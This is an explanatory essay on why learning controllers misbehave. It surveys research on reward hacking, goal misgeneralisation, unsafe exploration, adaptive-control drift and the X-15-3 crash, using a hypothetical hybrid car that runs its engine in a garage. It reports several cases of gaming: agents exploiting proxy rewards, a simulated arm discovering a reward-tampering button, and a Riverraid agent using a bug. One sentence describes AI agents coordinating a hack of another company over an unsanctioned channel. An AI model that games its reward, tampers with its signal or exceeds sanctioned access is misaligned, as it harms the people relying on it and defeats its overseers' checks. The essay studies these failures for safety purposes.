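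The cleaning robot has only eight possible policies, but a controller that can act at random, running the engine with any probability in any situation, has infinitely many. Skalse and colleagues prove that for the full set of such policies, no two rewards are safe from hacking unless both rank every policy the same way or one ranks all policies equally. Suppose the true reward subtracts both fuel and gas, and the measured one subtracts only fuel. If the designers allow every mixture of behaviours, some small change to the policy will save a little fuel but add enough gas to lower the true reward. Restricting the controller to a finite list of policies can prevent this, though considering only policies with nearly the best score does not.

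Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because a reward can count as hackable on account of two policies that a learner may never find. Hackability, they write, is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the measured reward to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the measured reward achieves less true reward than the reference policy. By this test, the garage car is hacking if it does worse than an ordinary hybrid that stays off all night. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its repair method rules out hacking in this sense.

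Small errors can also matter a great deal. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a valuable goal through a stepping stone, but after reaching the goal it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If its reward for being at the stepping stone is a twentieth of the goal's value, staying there forever earns a higher average reward than pursuing the goal. A full battery is a stepping stone to cheap driving. If Calo's designers added a small hourly bonus for a full battery, perhaps to speed up learning, the best policy might be to keep the battery full and hardly drive.

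### The first systematic experiments

The mathematics shows when reward hacking is possible, but in 2022 the evidence that it happened was still mostly anecdotal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately created flawed rewards and measured what controllers learned from them.

Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, a policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the pandemic task, it tightens, relaxes or keeps social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The last task is the Atari game Riverraid, where the player flies a plane up a river. The researchers wrote a "true"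 reward for each task and nine flawed rewards, or proxies, in all. They trained neural networks on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. They also varied the size of the networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
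| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
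| Glucose | Health risk in place of expense | Yes | No |

Larger networks produced worse results with five of the nine proxies. In four of those five cases, the change was abrupt, and the proxy reward jumped while the true reward dropped once networks passed a certain size.

The on-ramp is the clearest case. The designers want short commutes and reward high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the automated cars, which slowed highway traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop those cars on the ramp. As an illustration, suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and everyone drives at 20 metres a second, the average is 20. If it stops and the other nine drive at 25, the average rises to 22.5, but the passenger in the stopped car never gets home. Tests on small networks would not have revealed this problem, because those networks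 merged properly, and extrapolating from their results would have predicted that larger networks would merge too.

The pandemic and glucose cases are less persuasive as examples of harm. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions imposed while few infections are visible might provoke unrest. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. A patient who can't afford insulin may well prefer the cheaper treatment, but plenty of patients would choose the treatment learned from the proxy.

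The results in the table also depend on what the researchers varied. With the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement, using larger networks did not reduce the true reward, but training one network for longer eventually did. In the traffic task, more precise control of acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. Some of the Riverraid agents, trained to survive as long as possible without shooting, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulated clock kept running.

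Choosing a proxy that correlates strongly with the goal may not prevent hacking. Pan and colleagues found hacking even where the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was weaker in trained policies than in policies from the first 1 per cent of training, though still high. Only the proxy that replaced commuting time with speed at the merge had a negative correlation. *Correlated Proxies* finds that the same two quantities agree well when people drive normally. Both results can be right, since a correlation describes the behaviour in the data and optimisation produces new behaviour. For example, data from ordinary drivers would not include a car stopping permanently on a ramp to raise the average speed.

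Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward. Their detectors used a small network of known, moderate quality as a trusted policy. In each situation an unknown policy encountered, the detectors compared how likely it and the trusted policy were to choose each action. The more the two differed, the higher the unknown policy's anomaly score. The researchers measured how often a detector scored a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one, which guessing would do half the time.

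A detector that averaged the differences succeeded 88.9 per cent of the time in the bottleneck task, but only 52.7 per cent when speed replaced commuting time and 45.2 per cent in the pandemic task, which is worse than guessing. Another, which used the range of the differences, succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time in the pandemic task but only 57.1 per cent when the proxy measured speed only near the merge. No detector did well on every task. The test was also fairly small, with 74 policies, and fairly easy, because the researchers left out any policy they could not clearly label. With an ordinary hybrid as the trusted policy, such a detector would probably flag Calo's car for starting its engine in the night, but it would also flag a harmless new way of saving fuel.

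This was an early experiment with small networks. The count of five in nine doesn't estimate how often real objectives fail, because the researchers wrote the flaws themselves. But the tasks are still in use. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) tests a remedy on the traffic and pandemic simulations.

### Learning from a rescue or a button

The law review article *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) opens with a story about engineers training a drone to stay inside a circle and fly towards its centre. The drone improved for a while, but then began to turn away from the centre whenever it came near the edge, and flew out. The engineers eventually worked out that they had caused this by switching the drone off each time it left the circle during tests and having someone carry it back in to start again. The drone had learned that leaving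 the circle was a quick way to get back to the middle.

The story comes from a talk at a 2014 conference, and Lemley and Casey knew of no earlier account in print, so it is an anecdote without data. The mechanism is plausible, though, because the reward was for getting to the centre, even if someone else did the carrying. The engineers regarded the rescue as an interruption, but the learning algorithm treated it like any other result of an action.

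Calo's car could learn from its owner in a similar way. Suppose the owner ignores the car's messages but rushes to plug it in whenever the engine starts in the garage. A brief engine run would then reliably lead to a full charge from the mains, which scores close to −3.5. The policy would learn to start the engine to get plugged in, and would keep doing so on nights when the owner was away.

Researchers have deliberately built more direct shortcuts into simulations. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated robot arm earns reward for reaching a target without large, energy-hungry movements. It can also earn reward by staying in a particular region, which represents holding down a button that tampers with the reward. Random movements hardly ever reveal this second source of reward, but a standard learning algorithm consistently discovered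 it when an ordinary target happened to fall inside the region. Many uneventful episodes are therefore poor evidence that a controller has no such shortcut, since its task may never have led it to one.

Unsanctioned behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of another company, Hugging Face, over several days.

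### Recent controllers for buildings and robots

Some of the best recent evidence comes from engineers describing problems in their own systems. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) presents a learning controller for the chilled-water valves in a hotel's cooling system. Its reward weights comfort at 0.4 and energy at 0.6, with smaller penalties for moving the valve and holding it open. The comfort penalty reaches its maximum of 1 when a room is 2°C from its target. The controller is therefore penalized no more for a room 10°C too hot than for one 2°C too hot, at most 0.4 per step after weighting.

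The controller loses reward for each unit of energy it uses above a target. The formula also has a term that could reward it for using less than the target, but Ali and colleagues set that term to zero because the controller would otherwise earn reward for a closed valve "while comfort collapses". So far the controller has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units, where the software logs its recommendations but never carries them out. These runs cannot yet show whether other strategies of this kind remain.

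Bora's humanoid shows the same problem after training. For rough terrain, Bora removed a penalty on twisting the waist because it had been set for a robot with a different build. With no waist term in the reward, the joint turned to its mechanical limit of 45 degrees and stayed there for every step of the test. Every logged statistic improved. The twisted robot earned a reward of 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected robot, and fell 2.8 per cent of the time instead of 5.3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem would lead us to expect this, with the joint limit determining how far the waist could turn. This was one robot in one simulator, and the twisted waist was harmless, but an engineer comparing those numbers would have chosen the wrong policy.

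Bora argues that designers can make the same mistake in the tests that decide when a robot is ready for harder training. One such test averaged the error over all the joints and the whole movement, and passed the robot if the average was below 0.25 radians. The robot was supposed to lift a leg, but its hip missed the target by 59 degrees (about 1 radian) and both feet stayed on the ground. It still passed, because averaging the hip's error with the smaller errors elsewhere gave 0.06 to 0.07 radians.

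Other designers know what their rewards omit. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) trains a heating and cooling controller on energy use and on how far the temperature strays outside 20 to 26°C. The developers considered a measure of comfort that also included humidity and air movement, but their test building lacked the sensors for it. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a controller with a reward based on temperature alone. A separate rule overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 ppm, so the designers didn't have to weigh air quality against temperature in the reward.

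### Whether this is only careless specification

A sceptical engineer could blame these cases on poor design. Pan and colleagues introduced their flaws on purpose. Bora deleted a term that turned out to matter, then fixed the problem by giving the waist its own target. Ali and colleagues noticed the closed-valve strategy and removed the reward for it.

In all these cases, somebody who saw the problem could name the missing term, but the designer has to find it beforehand, among everything else that the objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that nobody can list every feature of the world that people care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers to people drafting contracts, who also have to turn what they want into terms that somebody can implement. Contracts leave gaps because people make mistakes, because some terms are hard to enforce,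 and because thinking and drafting cost money. For AI, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list the counterparts as designer error, things that are hard to measure, and engineering cost, and only the first of these could count as carelessness.

Completing the car's objective is difficult. Once the designers have added carbon monoxide, they might consider nitrogen oxides, noise, wear on the engine, and the heat of an exhaust pipe next to a stack of cardboard. Each needs a sensor or a model, and a weight relative to petrol use. The designers would have to decide, for example, how many litres of petrol a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth. Each air sensor also brings back the problem of the garage door, because it measures the air in one place and the designers care about the air in another.

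No list of hazards can be complete, but that doesn't excuse leaving out any particular one. Carbon monoxide would be near the top of any list of ways a parked petrol car can hurt its owner.

Designers also don't need to list everything that people value. An omission becomes dangerous when the controller can affect the missing feature, letting it get worse improves the score, and it can get bad enough to matter. A parked car with an engine, a motor and a charger can affect only a limited number of things. If its designers also forbade the engine to start while the car is parked indoors, they wouldn't need an exchange rate between petrol and gas. From their theorem, Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by limiting the available policies or the optimisation. Such limits get harder to write as a controller gains actuators. If the same software also ran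 the garage door, the ventilation fans and the boiler, its designers would have to consider combinations of individually harmless actions.

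## Behaviour that changes after testing

Suppose Calo's manufacturer tests its hybrid for several nights in a closed garage, and the engine never starts. The engine could still start in a customer's garage a month after the sale, for any of three reasons. The controller may be running the engine to gather data on the result, which researchers call *exploration*. Its policy may have changed gradually as it adapted to one household, which is *drift*. Or the policy may be unchanged, but the customer's garage differs from the test garage in some way that matters. This is usually called *distributional shift*, because the situations a controller encounters in use follow a different distribution from those it learned from.

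| | Exploration | Drift | Distributional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy rate the engine run as the best action? | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Has the policy changed since the sale? | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Which other cars would do the same? | Any car, on random nights | Cars in similar households | Every car in a similar garage |
| Would freezing the controller at the factory prevent it? | Yes | Yes | No |

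Calo's original story combines exploration and drift. The car had to try an overnight run before it could learn that the run saves fuel, and its policy then changed so that it kept repeating the run. The variant with the forgotten cable is closer to distributional shift, because only the missing cable is new that evening.

### Trying things to see what happens

A learning controller can't find out what an action does unless it takes the action or has data from something else that did. One common method, epsilon-greedy, usually picks the best action found so far, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. If the car chooses each night between doing nothing, running the engine and messaging its owner, and ε is 0.05, it will run the engine by chance on an average of one night in 60. After 30 nights, about 40 per cent of cars will have done so at least once. In a fleet of 10,000,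 about 167 engines would run each night.

Even a perfect objective wouldn't prevent this. A car that lost a million points for poisoning someone would still have to run the engine before it could learn from the penalty.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an influential early account of the problem. They point out that neither epsilon-greedy nor R-max, a method that treats untried actions optimistically, tries to avoid dangerous situations. A car using R-max would probably run its engine within the first few nights. They also warn that more sophisticated exploration could be worse than random actions, because it follows one plan for a long time.

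The garage shows why. If the car makes a fresh choice every minute, with the same ε, its engine runs for about 8 minutes of an eight-hour night and emits roughly 10 grams of carbon monoxide at EPA's average rate. If it chooses once and keeps to its choice until morning, the engine emits 570 grams. (Repeated cold starts would narrow the gap.)

Engineers often program learning controllers to avoid dangerous actions. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a learning helicopter with a fixed routine that takes over and makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but it does little against hazards they did not foresee.

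They also argue that a little prior knowledge can make exploration much safer. For example, anyone who wants to learn about tigers knows that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. Almost every driver knows that exhaust is poisonous, but someone has to supply that knowledge to a controller that has only ever received fuel readings.

The 2016 paper called for test environments full of different pitfalls, and in 2019 OpenAI released such a suite, Safety Gym, in which simulated robots must reach targets without touching hazards. Exploring safely on real equipment is still difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) considers "single-life" problems, where the controller must avoid harm from its first trial. Its example is choosing a drug dose for a new patient, who may not respond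 as expected from other patients' records. According to the paper, existing methods either fail to ensure safety during training or need a lot of computation to check each action.

Their own method relies on a conventional controller at first and gives the learned policy more influence in situations it has experienced often. They report that in simulations it stayed within the specified safety limits during training, even when the parameters of the conventional controller's model were wrong by more than 60 per cent.

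### Small changes and a sudden result

Drift can be hard to notice because a policy may change steadily while the behaviour stays the same. Suppose the car starts its engine whenever the battery is below a threshold of 20 per cent. The family lives at the bottom of a steep hill, so the car does better in the mornings with more charge, and the learning software raises the threshold by 2 percentage points a week. The family usually gets home with the battery at 45 per cent, so the engine stays off in the garage for twelve weeks. In the thirteenth week the threshold reaches 46 per cent, and the engine starts soon after the family parks.

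An engineer reviewing any one of those updates would see a small change and a small fuel saving. Another household, which gets home with 70 per cent, would have no trouble for three more months.

Something like this contributed to a death in 1967, in an aircraft whose controller adjusted only a few numbers.

### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that was launched from under a bomber's wing and flew to the edge of space. Near the top of its flight, the air was so thin that moving the tail surfaces had almost no effect. On the way down, their effect grew very quickly, so a controller had to handle an aircraft that responded very differently from one minute to the next. Hovakimyan recounts in lecture slides on adaptive control that autopilot designers had faced this problem since the early 1950s, when they found that no single fixed setting suited every height and speed.

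This setting is the *gain*, which determines how far the controller moves a surface for a given error in the aircraft's rate of rotation. If the gain is too low, the aircraft wallows, and if it's too high, the corrections overshoot in alternating directions and the aircraft shakes. Roughly, the shaking starts when the gain multiplied by the effect of the surfaces exceeds some limit, so when the surfaces become ten times as effective, the highest safe gain falls to a tenth.

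Two of the three X-15s used fixed gains that the pilot could select. The other, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that it raised its own gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reduce the rule to one quantity:

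y = |filtered control signal| − k

The filter passes only frequencies at which instability was likely, and k is the largest oscillation the designers would accept. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative.

The rule assumes, sometimes wrongly, that a quiet signal means a stable aircraft. NASA found that a large or rapid command from the pilot could push the electronics to their limits and hide the oscillation that the gain changer was supposed to detect. The gain then rose past the safe value when it needed to fall. Slack in the mechanical linkages caused a similar problem during re-entry, because the gain stayed at its maximum until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack. The aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

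On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 on its 65th flight, which Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc, causing an electrical disturbance that lasted nearly three minutes. The disturbance made control unreliable, warning lights came on, and the nose drifted to the right. Ground controllers had also seen signs of trouble, but they kept telling Adams that he looked good.

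Almost four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it after three turns, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that keeps itself going, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees a second. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

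According to NASA, the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so once one axis had used all the available movement, the other had none. The violent motions therefore continued until they exceeded what the structure could bear. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from the limit cycle.

Barshi and colleagues don't blame only the controller. The arcing experiment had never undergone environmental tests, because managers didn't require them for equipment they considered non-critical. Ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. Adams should have switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control of the small steering rockets, and the evidence suggests that he forgot. The original investigators gave some attention to vertigo and recommended screening future pilots for it, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and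 his Aircraft*. But Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams's flying during the climb or the experiments. A companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), likewise traces the loss to electrical, control and instrument failures acting together, along with the pilot's decisions.

The hazard was partly foreseen, since engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to go into limit cycles at high gain. They had not prepared for an untested experiment, misleading instruments and a spin that would send the aircraft into increasingly dense air while the controller was in a limit cycle.

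Dydek and colleagues asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have kept the aircraft under control. They simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path, spun and developed a limit cycle. Adams had recovered from the spin, but the simulated aircraft did not, because the model included no equivalent of a pilot's recovery technique.

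They then replaced the MH-96 with a design that accounts for the limits of the control surfaces. When a surface is fully deflected, some of the remaining error comes from that limit and does not indicate whether the controller's settings are wrong. The new design calculates this share of the error, subtracts it, and adapts only to the rest. In the same simulation, the aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), develops this approach further.

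From this they conclude that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. One simulated failure can't establish that much. No flight recordings show that the disturbance reduced one surface's effect by 80 per cent, and the controller's designers, working forty years after the accident, knew what had gone wrong. The narrower result is still useful because it shows that the tendency to misread a saturated signal belonged to the MH-96 and not to adaptive control in general.

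### Stability proofs and the parts left out of the model

By the early 1980s, theorists had proved several adaptive methods stable, assuming that engineers know the basic form of the system they are controlling. That assumption is slightly wrong in practice, because every real machine has some fast behaviour that its model omits, such as the flexing of a shaft or the delay in a valve. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that this omitted behaviour, together with the small disturbances that real sensors pick up, can make an adaptive controller with a valid proof of stability go unstable.

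The mechanism takes only a little algebra. Suppose a controller sends the command

u = ar − ky

where r is the output that the operator asks for, y is the measured output, and a and k are gains that the controller adjusts. Let e be the difference between y and the output of an ideal system. A standard rule changes k at the rate

dk/dt = γey

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. A similar rule adjusts a, and when r is constant it settles only once the average error is zero.

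With a small ripple added to the sensor reading, the average error can still be zero, but e and y rise and fall together, so the average of their product equals the variance of y, which is positive. The gain k therefore climbs at γ times that variance for as long as the ripple lasts, even though an operator who looked only at the average output would see perfect control.

Rising gain does no harm in the engineers' model. In the best-known example from the 1985 paper, the model is 2/(s + 1), a system that responds gradually to each command and stays stable however large k becomes. (The variable s is the standard notation for describing how a system responds over time.) The real system is

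2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra factor is a fast, well-damped response that an engineer could reasonably ignore. With it, the system becomes unstable when k exceeds about 17. If γ is 1 and the ripple in the reading has an amplitude of 0.1, the variance is 0.005 and k takes about 53 minutes to climb from 1 to 17, so a half-hour test would end before the problem appeared.

The MH-96 used a different rule, but its gain also rose while the signal it relied on gave no sign of danger. A domestic boiler could develop the same fault. During a mild autumn the burner hardly has to change its output, and a controller that adjusts its own gain could drift a long way unnoticed. On the first cold night, the air supply might start to swing back and forth, leaving the flame short of oxygen on each swing.

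Engineers responded to Rohrs and colleagues by changing the adaptation rules. A *dead zone* stops adaptation whenever the error is no larger than the expected noise. Other rules pull the gains back towards their starting values or keep them within fixed bounds. These changes work well when the designer can reasonably estimate the maximum size of the disturbances and the omitted dynamics.

### A frozen policy in a new place

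Freezing a controller removes exploration and drift, but the conditions it operates in can still differ from those in its training. Amodei and colleagues observe that a learning system in unfamiliar conditions may perform badly while estimating that it is performing well. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clear recordings makes mistakes on noisy ones, often with high confidence. They add that a safety check that relies on a trained model may fail silently for the same reason.

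Statisticians can sometimes correct for the difference. If a situation x made up a share p₀(x) of the training data and makes up a share p*(x) of real use, they can give each example of it a weight of

p*(x)/p₀(x)

Suppose one in 10,000 simulated nights was spent in a closed garage, but three in ten real nights are. Each of those simulated nights then gets a weight of 3,000, and the estimate depends almost entirely on a few of them. If the simulator had no closed garages, p₀ is zero and there are no examples to weight.

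The correction also assumes that the same situation leads to the same results in training and in use. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable. Two garages can look identical to the car's sensors even though one leaks into a bedroom and the other stands at the end of the garden.

The most obvious result of unfamiliar conditions is incompetence, such as a cleaning robot falling down the stairs. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the policy remains competent but its behaviour serves the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The player runs from left to right past monsters and pits to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level.

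The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained policy still avoided the monsters and pits, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and getting to the end had always produced the same score, so the reward had not favoured either goal. When the researchers moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, the failure became much less common.

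This differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct. Shah and colleagues (2022) make this point in the title of their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. So the makers of Calo's car could include carbon monoxide in the objective, measure it perfectly in the simulator, and still sell a dangerous car.

Suppose every simulated garage has a working charger. The car loses a lot of reward for running its engine indoors, and it learns never to do so. But in these simulations a live charging cable is as reliable a sign of a garage as the walls are, so the policy may have learned to keep the engine off only when the cable is live. That policy would pass every test in a garage with a charger, but if the family forgot to plug the car in one night, it would act as if the car were parked on the street and could run the engine indoors.

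Later research has looked for training methods that make this less likely. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of training on varied environments. Ordinary training maximises the average score. If one simulated garage in a thousand has no charger, a policy that gets that garage wrong loses only a thousandth of the penalty on average, and training may never correct it. The alternative is to find the environments where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those. The researchers prove that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that nearly maximises the average score, but not training that nearly minimises the worst shortfall. In their experiments, which used simple grid worlds, existing methods of the second kind were more robust but did not always find the ideal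 policy. Neither kind of training can help if every simulated garage has a charger, so somebody still has to think of including a garage without one.

### Whether to freeze the controller

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration calls frozen systems *learned* AI and adaptive ones *learning* AI. The distinction matters to a regulator because evidence from testing applies only to the version tested. A learning system may have changed a month later, so assurance has to continue while it is in use.

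The two categories cover a wide range of machines. The MH-96 kept adjusting itself in flight, but it changed only one gain per axis, and engineers could in principle test the aircraft across the full range of each gain. Nobody could test a neural network with a million adjustable numbers that thoroughly. How far a controller's policy can move from the tested one is probably a better guide to the danger than whether it moves at all.

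Freezing a controller has large practical advantages. Every car of a model behaves the same way in the same conditions, so experience from the whole fleet counts as evidence about each car. After an accident, an investigator can load the same policy and repeat the conditions. A frozen controller is also less likely to hide a fault. X-15 pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the adaptive gain compensated for the failures, and NASA counted this as a success. In a house, a learning controller might compensate for a boiler's partly blocked flue and keep the rooms warm, so that nobody calls a technician.

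X-15 pilots had good reasons to like adaptation. During re-entry, the adaptive MH-96 controller damped out the aircraft's oscillations before the heaviest forces began, while the fixed-gain system usually did not. NASA considered X-15-3, which carried the MH-96, superior to the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. It also found that engineers could design a satisfactory system without accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. That would be just as useful to someone making one controller for thousands of different houses.

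The accident record can't settle the question. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the 1967 crash as the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, but few vehicles have had such systems. X-15-3, the aircraft that crashed, made 65 of the programme's 199 flights, so if every flight had been equally risky, there was about a one-in-three chance that the one fatal accident would happen to it.

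For Calo's car, the choice is easier if the makers consider each function separately. The car could save fuel on every drive by learning a family's commute, and a mistake would usually waste a little petrol. Learning when to start the engine while parked saves half a litre a day in the invented example, but a mistake could kill people. The makers could freeze the rule for starting a parked engine and let the car adapt while someone is driving it.

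Where a fixed setting performs too poorly, engineers can use *gain scheduling*, in which the controller switches between settings they worked out in advance for different conditions. They can therefore test each setting before the controller goes into use.

A frozen policy can also become less suitable over time as families move, sensors wear out, or someone converts the room above the garage into a bedroom. Makers can collect new data, retrain the policy and release it as a new frozen version, as the developers of the Chinese power-station controller planned to do every few months. Each release can bring back the hazards of drift all at once, so it needs approval and a way to undo it, but the makers can test the new policy before releasing it.

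## Why ordinary testing misses these hazards

A maker that tests every policy before release will catch only the hazards that its tests can reveal. Suppose Calo's manufacturer lends 100 cars to 100 households for 90 nights, and no engine runs dangerously in a garage. The argument that the hazard could still be there rests on five premises:

- The dangerous combination of conditions is rare.
- The simulator or test bench does not represent the quantity that does the harm.
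- The testers share the designers' assumptions.
- Optimisation favours policies that exploit errors in the simulator.
- The policy that the makers tested may not be the one in use.

Each premise is open to objection, but a hazard can get through even if only one of them holds.

### A rare combination of ordinary conditions

Suppose the engine run is dangerous only when the family has forgotten to plug in the cable, the battery is low, the garage door is shut, the house draws air from the garage, the night is cold, and the car's controller predicts a long drive in the morning. If each condition holds independently on one night in ten, all six coincide on one night in a million.

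If a dangerous run has probability p each night, a trial of n independent nights has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of seeing none. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean trial would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Nights without a dangerous run | Car-nights | Upper bound on the nightly rate | Runs a year at that rate in 100,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
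| 100 cars for 90 nights | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 12,200 |
| 1,000 cars for a year | 365,000 | 1 in 122,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 cars for 30 nights | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 36 |
| 100,000 cars for 3 years | 110 million | 1 in 36.5 million | 1 |

If one run in a million is dangerous, the 100-car trial would produce an average of 0.009 dangerous runs, with a more than 99 per cent chance of producing none. A fleet of 100,000 cars would produce an average of about 36 a year.

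Even the figure of 9,000 overstates how much the trial covers, because each car spends its 90 nights in the same garage. If the danger depends mainly on the house, the makers have sampled 100 houses, and a clean result shows only that fewer than about 3 per cent of houses are dangerous.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made the same kind of argument about software for aircraft and reactors. In their example, the target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission, so engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Littlewood likewise says in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically claim are "relatively modest".

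Testers can stage a rare combination of conditions instead of waiting for it to occur, which is the reason for adversarial testing. Six yes-or-no conditions make 64 combinations, which a team could stage in 64 nights, but somebody first has to identify those six. Twenty candidate conditions would make more than a million combinations.

The conditions also tend to occur together. On cold nights people shut the garage door, and the house draws in more garage air. The true rate could therefore be far above one in a million in January but close to zero in July, when a 90-night summer trial would be running.

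Simulation is another way around the problem. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers could verify extreme reliability in a system that makes decisions slowly, if they can test it much faster than it normally runs. They set such systems aside because real-time controllers are rarely that slow. But Calo's car makes only one relevant decision a night. A simulator that ran ten nights a second would cover 3 million nights in three and a half days, so the hazard's rarity would no longer matter, provided the simulator modelled the danger accurately.

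### Tests that leave out the gas

*Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes simulators with wrong parameters from simulators that lack a mechanism. A simulator that models fuel, batteries and roads but not air cannot represent the carbon monoxide that kills the household. Simulating three million nights would give a precise estimate of petrol use but no information about carbon monoxide.

Some standard remedies deal only with wrong simulator parameters. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains that in domain randomisation, engineers vary these parameters widely during training so that the policy learns to cope with many conditions. In system identification, they fit the parameters to measurements from the real system. If the simulator doesn't model air at all, it has no ventilation rate for engineers to vary or fit.

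Physical tests can also leave out the gas, because technicians who run an engine indoors usually protect themselves by attaching an extraction hose to the exhaust pipe.

Two short equations are enough to follow carbon monoxide from the garage to the bedrooms, so this is easy to fix, but only once somebody has thought of carbon monoxide.

A more general objection is that policies trained in simulators often work well on real machines. But success of this kind may not tell us much about what the simulator omits. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines the gap between simulation and reality for a policy π as

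G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

where ψ is the score on the task. If ψ is the petrol saved, the gap for Calo's car could be zero. The simulator predicts a saving of half a litre a day, the real car saves half a litre a day, and the family is poisoned.

### Testers who think like the designers

During a trial, somebody could still notice the engine running at night and ask why. Butler and Finelli point out that testers have to produce each result and also judge whether it is correct. If a log shows the engine running from two until six and filling the battery, someone checking fuel economy may consider that a success.

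Suppose designers and testers each overlook one hazard in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one hazard in a hundred gets past both groups. If they overlook the same hazards, one in ten gets past both, because the testers catch nothing the designers missed.

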